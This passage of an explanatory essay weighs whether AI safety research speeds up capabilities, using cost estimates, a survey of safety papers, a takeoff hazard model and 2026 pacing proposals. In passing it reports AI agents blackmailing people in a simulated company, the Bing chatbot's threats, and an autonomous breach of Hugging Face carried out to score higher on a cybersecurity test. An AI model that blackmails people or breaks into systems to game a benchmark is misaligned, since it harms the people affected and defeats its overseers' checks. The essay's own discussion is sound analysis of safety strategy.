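The comparison with the climber also assumes that the first fall ends the climb. If AI fails in year 3 and developers carry on, it may fail again in year 6. The total damage is then 45 without the safety measure and 36 with it, so preventing the early failure was right. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger but is obviously still worth doing. They reply that in reality the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

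Their argument against safety measures is therefore strongest if an early disaster would make people stop or slow AI development. Small failures, such as the Bing chatbot's threats, have not had this effect. A failure that killed 10,000 people might well stop development, at least for a time, but nobody has seen how governments and companies would react to an AI disaster of that size.

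## Weighing the time lost against the safety gained

Premise 6 is that the time lost outweighs the safety gained. Comparing the two requires a common unit, which most of the debate about capabilities externalities lacks. In 2023 one researcher, who thought *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* exaggerated the problem, asked for numbers and offered three.

### An estimate with three numbers

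- A is the number of researchers who work on safety, as a share of all AI researchers. The researcher put it at 1 to 10 per cent.
- B is how much these people speed up capabilities if they ignore the issue when they choose projects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess was 10 per cent.
- C is the harm from a month of faster capabilities, divided by the benefit of a month of faster safety research. The guess was 10.

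Suppose safety researchers are a tenth of the field and work for 100 months. If B is 10 per cent, they bring capabilities forward by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 months, which is one month. That month does as much harm as ten months of safety research does good, so the work keeps 90 per cent of its value. In general, the harm divided by the value of the safety research is A × B × C.

C is above 1 because faster capabilities progress leaves less time for every kind of preparation, not just safety research. If safety research is one of ten equally useful kinds, C is 10.

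| A | B | C | Harm as a share of the value of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | Ten times the value |

At 100 per cent the harm cancels the benefit, and premise 6 is true of anything above that.

The researcher thought the real figure was nearer 1 per cent. The estimate counts safety research as a tenth of all useful preparation but treats capabilities research as the only thing that brings advanced AI closer. Cheaper chips, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people also bring it closer. If capabilities research accounts for less than 30 per cent of the total, a loss of 10 per cent falls below 3 per cent.

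C also converts days of capabilities progress into days of safety research, a common unit that the advice to improve the balance between safety and capabilities lacked. Suppose one project speeds up safety research by ten days and capabilities by half a day, while another speeds up safety research by one day and capabilities not at all. The second has the better ratio. But if C is 10, the first is worth 10 − 10 × 0.5 = 5 days of safety research and the second only one. The second project is better only if C is above 18.

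### Testing the inputs

Most of the disagreement is about B. The researcher's impression was that other people in AI safety put it at about 1, and often nearer 10 for good alignment research. A B of 10 means that safety researchers speed up capabilities ten times as much as they would if they were trying to. This could happen if thousands of capabilities researchers were working on similar ideas and a few safety researchers had a different one.

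Training on human feedback (RLHF) offers a rough check. About five years passed between the first project in 2017 and ChatGPT. If A and B are both 10 per cent, safety research brought capabilities forward by 1 per cent of that time, or 18 days. Habryka's figures imply that RLHF alone, through ChatGPT, brought AGI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks, or 1.5 to 3 per cent of the five years. With C at 10, the loss is 15 to 31 per cent of the value of all the safety research from that period. If Christiano's guess of a few days is used instead, the loss is about 2 per cent.

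Both results are too low if other safety techniques also sped up AI. If safety teams brought reasoning models, and all the progress that followed them, forward by six months, that alone would cancel more than 60 per cent of the value of the research over the eight years to 2025. However, the researcher thought C had been far below 10 in the past, when people were doing little else to prepare, and a lower C reduces all these figures. In the same debate, one participant thought faster progress had been good on balance until about GPT-3, and another until about GPT-2.

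Counting researchers to find A makes less sense now that AI systems do much of the research. A takeoff model described below assigns 5 per cent of each company's computing power to safety and 50 per cent to capabilities research, which gives an A of about 9 per cent. Critics of automated safety research expect it to get about 5 per cent of companies' AI labour. These are guesses too, but they fall within the 2023 range.

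C has probably changed the most. The researcher expected it to rise as the rest of the world began to prepare, and there are signs that this is happening. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If safety research is now one of fifty equally useful kinds of preparation, a loss of 10 per cent becomes a loss of 50 per cent.

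Urgency doesn't raise C by itself. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If so, each month is a large part of the time left, and losing one does more harm. But speeding up safety research by a month also becomes more valuable, so the ratio between the harm and the benefit need not change.

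Faster AI research also reduces the time lost when safety work brings an advance forward. If a company's research moves twice as fast, an advance that used to take it a month takes two weeks, so getting that advance early saves it only two weeks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and they now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

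Safety researchers could avoid most of the lost time by staying away from topics that help capabilities. One researcher guessed that giving up 30 per cent of topics is at least two to four times as bad as cutting the work on every topic by 30 per cent. Suppose there are ten equally promising topics, and progress on each grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. Cutting every team by 30 per cent loses 16 per cent of the progress, because the first people on a topic achieve the most. Closing three topics without reassigning their staff loses 30 per cent. If the staff move to the other seven, the loss is again 16 per cent.

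The guess therefore seems too high for researchers who can easily change topics. Even so, giving up 16 per cent of safety progress to avoid a loss of 10 per cent is not worthwhile. If B is 1, the loss is 100 per cent, and avoiding most of it is well worth giving up 16 per cent.

Some people dismiss such estimates because they think today's safety research achieves little. The researcher replied that the real disagreement is then about whether the research is useful, since useless work is a waste even if it does no harm. But its usefulness also affects the estimate, because C compares the harm of safety research with its benefit. If the benefit is a tenth of what the researcher assumed, C rises to 100 and a loss of 10 per cent becomes 100 per cent.

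### Whether safety research has to wait for stronger models

The value of a month also depends on what safety researchers can do with it. In 2023, Anthropic argued that safety research requires frontier systems, and OpenAI argued that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. If they are right, slowing capabilities also slows safety research, so a month's delay gains less than a month of progress on safety.

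A 2026 analysis tested this on 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much each one's main result depended on advanced AI. It found too little evidence to score 44 of them. The table shows the other 477 and, separately, the 96 that other researchers cited most per year.

| What the main result required | All scored works | Most cited |
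|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Weaker models were enough, but stronger ones helped | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

One study in the middle group found that AI agents would blackmail people in a simulated company. Testing frontier models made the finding more relevant, but DeepSeek R1, which was behind the frontier, also blackmailed people in 79 per cent of trials. One method in the last group has a model reason about its safety rules before it answers. OpenAI demonstrated this only on o1, then one of the most capable models.

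Subjects differ more than the averages suggest. All 43 works on theory, and 86.5 per cent of those on interpretability, needed no AI model or only weaker ones. Stronger models helped with 62.5 per cent of the work on evaluations. Research on controlling untrusted models depended on frontier models most often, but in only 8.9 per cent of cases, probably because a weak model can do little to resist its controls.

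The field has not become more dependent on frontier models as they have improved. The share of works that required one fell from 6.5 per cent in 2023 to 1.9 per cent in 2025.

The machine classification is only roughly reliable. The author scored ten works by hand and agreed with the model on five. On the other five, their scores differed by one level, always between work for which weaker models were enough and work that stronger models helped. The share in the table's middle row is therefore uncertain. The figure for frontier dependence seems more reliable, since it reached only 5 per cent in a sample of 100 even when the author rewrote the instructions to favour that classification. But the analysis can't include unpublished research inside companies, which may depend more on frontier models.

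The small share of work that requires frontier models may also partly reflect a selection effect. Researchers choose questions they can answer with the models they have, so those without access to frontier models rarely attempt work that requires them.

All this suggests that most kinds of safety research could continue during a slowdown. Researchers could keep studying today's frontier models and would have to wait only for results about systems that don't exist yet. However, those results may be the most important, because a stronger model may fail in ways that no current model does.

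### When delay lowers risk and when it doesn't

Even if safety research continues, a delay leaves people living longer with the systems they already have. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes both effects in a model of a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development. It begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The danger at any moment is:

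hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the monthly danger from using a system of a given ability. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how much ability developers add. Both hazards are proportional to e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. S grows by about 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research multiplies both hazards by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75 per cent.

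Suppose everyone stops capabilities research for the first twelve months but continues safety research. The extra knowledge cuts the hazard after the pause from 1.39 to 0.49. The systems already in use add about 0.02 during the pause, for a total of 0.51, so the chance of a catastrophe falls to 40 per cent. Delay helps in this model only because people use the time to learn. If nobody learned anything during that year, the chance would rise slightly, to almost 76 per cent.

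It also matters when the delay comes. Gan's formulas give these results for a pause of one month, if computing power doesn't grow during the pause:

| When the pause begins | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| At the start | 72% |
| After 15 months, halfway up the scale of ability | 74% |
| About ten days before the end | 82% |

At the start, the systems in use are fairly safe and almost all the danger lies ahead, so extra knowledge can reduce the most risk. Near the end, most of the steps are over, and each month of pause exposes people to a very dangerous system for another month. With these numbers, a pause does more harm than good if it begins after roughly the first 16 months. This contradicts the common idea of saving a lead for the last moment. But the result assumes that the dangerous system stays in use during the pause. A company that also took the system out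 of service would avoid much of that hazard, so a late pause could help too.

Gan's model largely assumes the benefit of delay. The figures of 75 and 40 per cent are judgements from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In that example, the 40 per cent was for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan applied it to a twelve-month pause and chose the rate of safety learning to match. If safety research achieves much less than this in a year, a month of delay is worth much less too. Many people would also start from a lower risk, since surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

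The model includes a drawback of safety research that A × B × C leaves out. When research makes AI safer, competing companies have less reason to hold back. If each month of safety research produced 25 per cent more knowledge and the companies kept to their old speed, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies would move more computing power into capabilities research, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent.

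In the cases where Gan made safety research more productive, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. This is more than the 1 to 10 per cent in the 2023 estimate, even though nobody in Gan's model learns anything about capabilities from safety research. The research is still worth doing, because most of the gain remains.

### The case for slowing down on purpose

If each extra month before dangerous AI arrives is so valuable, people could try to gain months as well as avoid losing them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observed that people who feared AI had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. Grace did not claim to know that slowing down was right, but thought the first guess should be a strong "probably" and that the idea deserved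 as much ambition as technical research.

Some people dismissed the idea of slowing AI down partly because they believed nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace answers with technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, such as nuclear energy, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, although countries never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. Valuable technologies also stall for no good reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939.

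These examples show that people can resist economic pressure to develop a technology, but resisting it is harder with AI. Unlike AI, human cloning wasn't earning any company billions when people decided against it. Another of Grace's examples shows that delay can also harm people. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year.

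Grace also questions whether coordination requires a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Nearly everybody avoids eating sand, and this takes no enforcement because nobody gains by eating it. Similarly, if a certain kind of AI would probably destroy its makers, they need only understand that to have a reason not to build it. This argument works well for a developer who expects only disaster from the project, but less well for one who sees a fair chance of a huge reward or who expects a competitor to build the same system anyway.

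Many ways of slowing down require no ban. Funders can move money to less dangerous research, governments can limit the supply of chips, and companies can agree in advance on what would make them pause. A journal could confirm that a scientist was first to a result without publishing the details, which would remove one incentive to spread it. (The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.)

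Some opponents reply that a slowdown would mainly affect careful developers in the United States and let reckless ones elsewhere overtake them. Others call it futile because dangerous AI would still arrive a few years later. Grace responds to the second group that people who think about AI tend to treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. The value of a few extra years depends on what people do with them.

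### Pacing in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the idea had support inside the leading companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They pointed out that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its training after a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach was part of an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that all the leading AI labs needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

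Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The voluntary accord commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk through better safety work but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from moving fast.

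In Gan's model, a rule that set one pace for three competing companies, in their joint interest, would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. If only one company kept to that pace, the others would slow down somewhat and the chance would fall to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the improvement under the rule. The rule would be close to a ban on capabilities research, which would get only 0.06 per cent of the companies' computing power. The takeoff would end as soon as 69 months only because computing power in the model keeps doubling every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the chance of a catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

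Publishing everything could have the same effect as a rule. If every company immediately shared all its capabilities findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. But Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

Anthropic's six-week training delay shows how little one company's restraint may change. The delay was meant mainly to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks.

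Competitors who don't wait could further reduce the effect on the whole field. By Gan's figures for the start of a takeoff, a delay of two and a half days would lower a 75 per cent risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. How Anthropic uses the six weeks could easily matter more. If better security stops someone from stealing the model, it may save much more time than the delay gains.

Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using new models in AI research. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too little and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the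 Grand Canyon. Even if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from the most dangerous ones, the waits would add up to 84 days.

OpenAI has proposed limits on perplexity, which might hold companies back for longer. But Larsen and colleagues warn that a developer could get around them, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly.

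These disagreements are partly about how much time safety requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Christiano once guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano also wants a pause in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Christiano sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

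Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he accepts part of the differential technology argument. Anthropic's strategy is to get other companies to copy its safety practices, for instance by attracting recruits who then tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. He writes that this works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Whether the strategy has been worth it, as he claims, depends on how many of those practices other companies would have adopted anyway and how soon they would have made the same advances without Anthropic.
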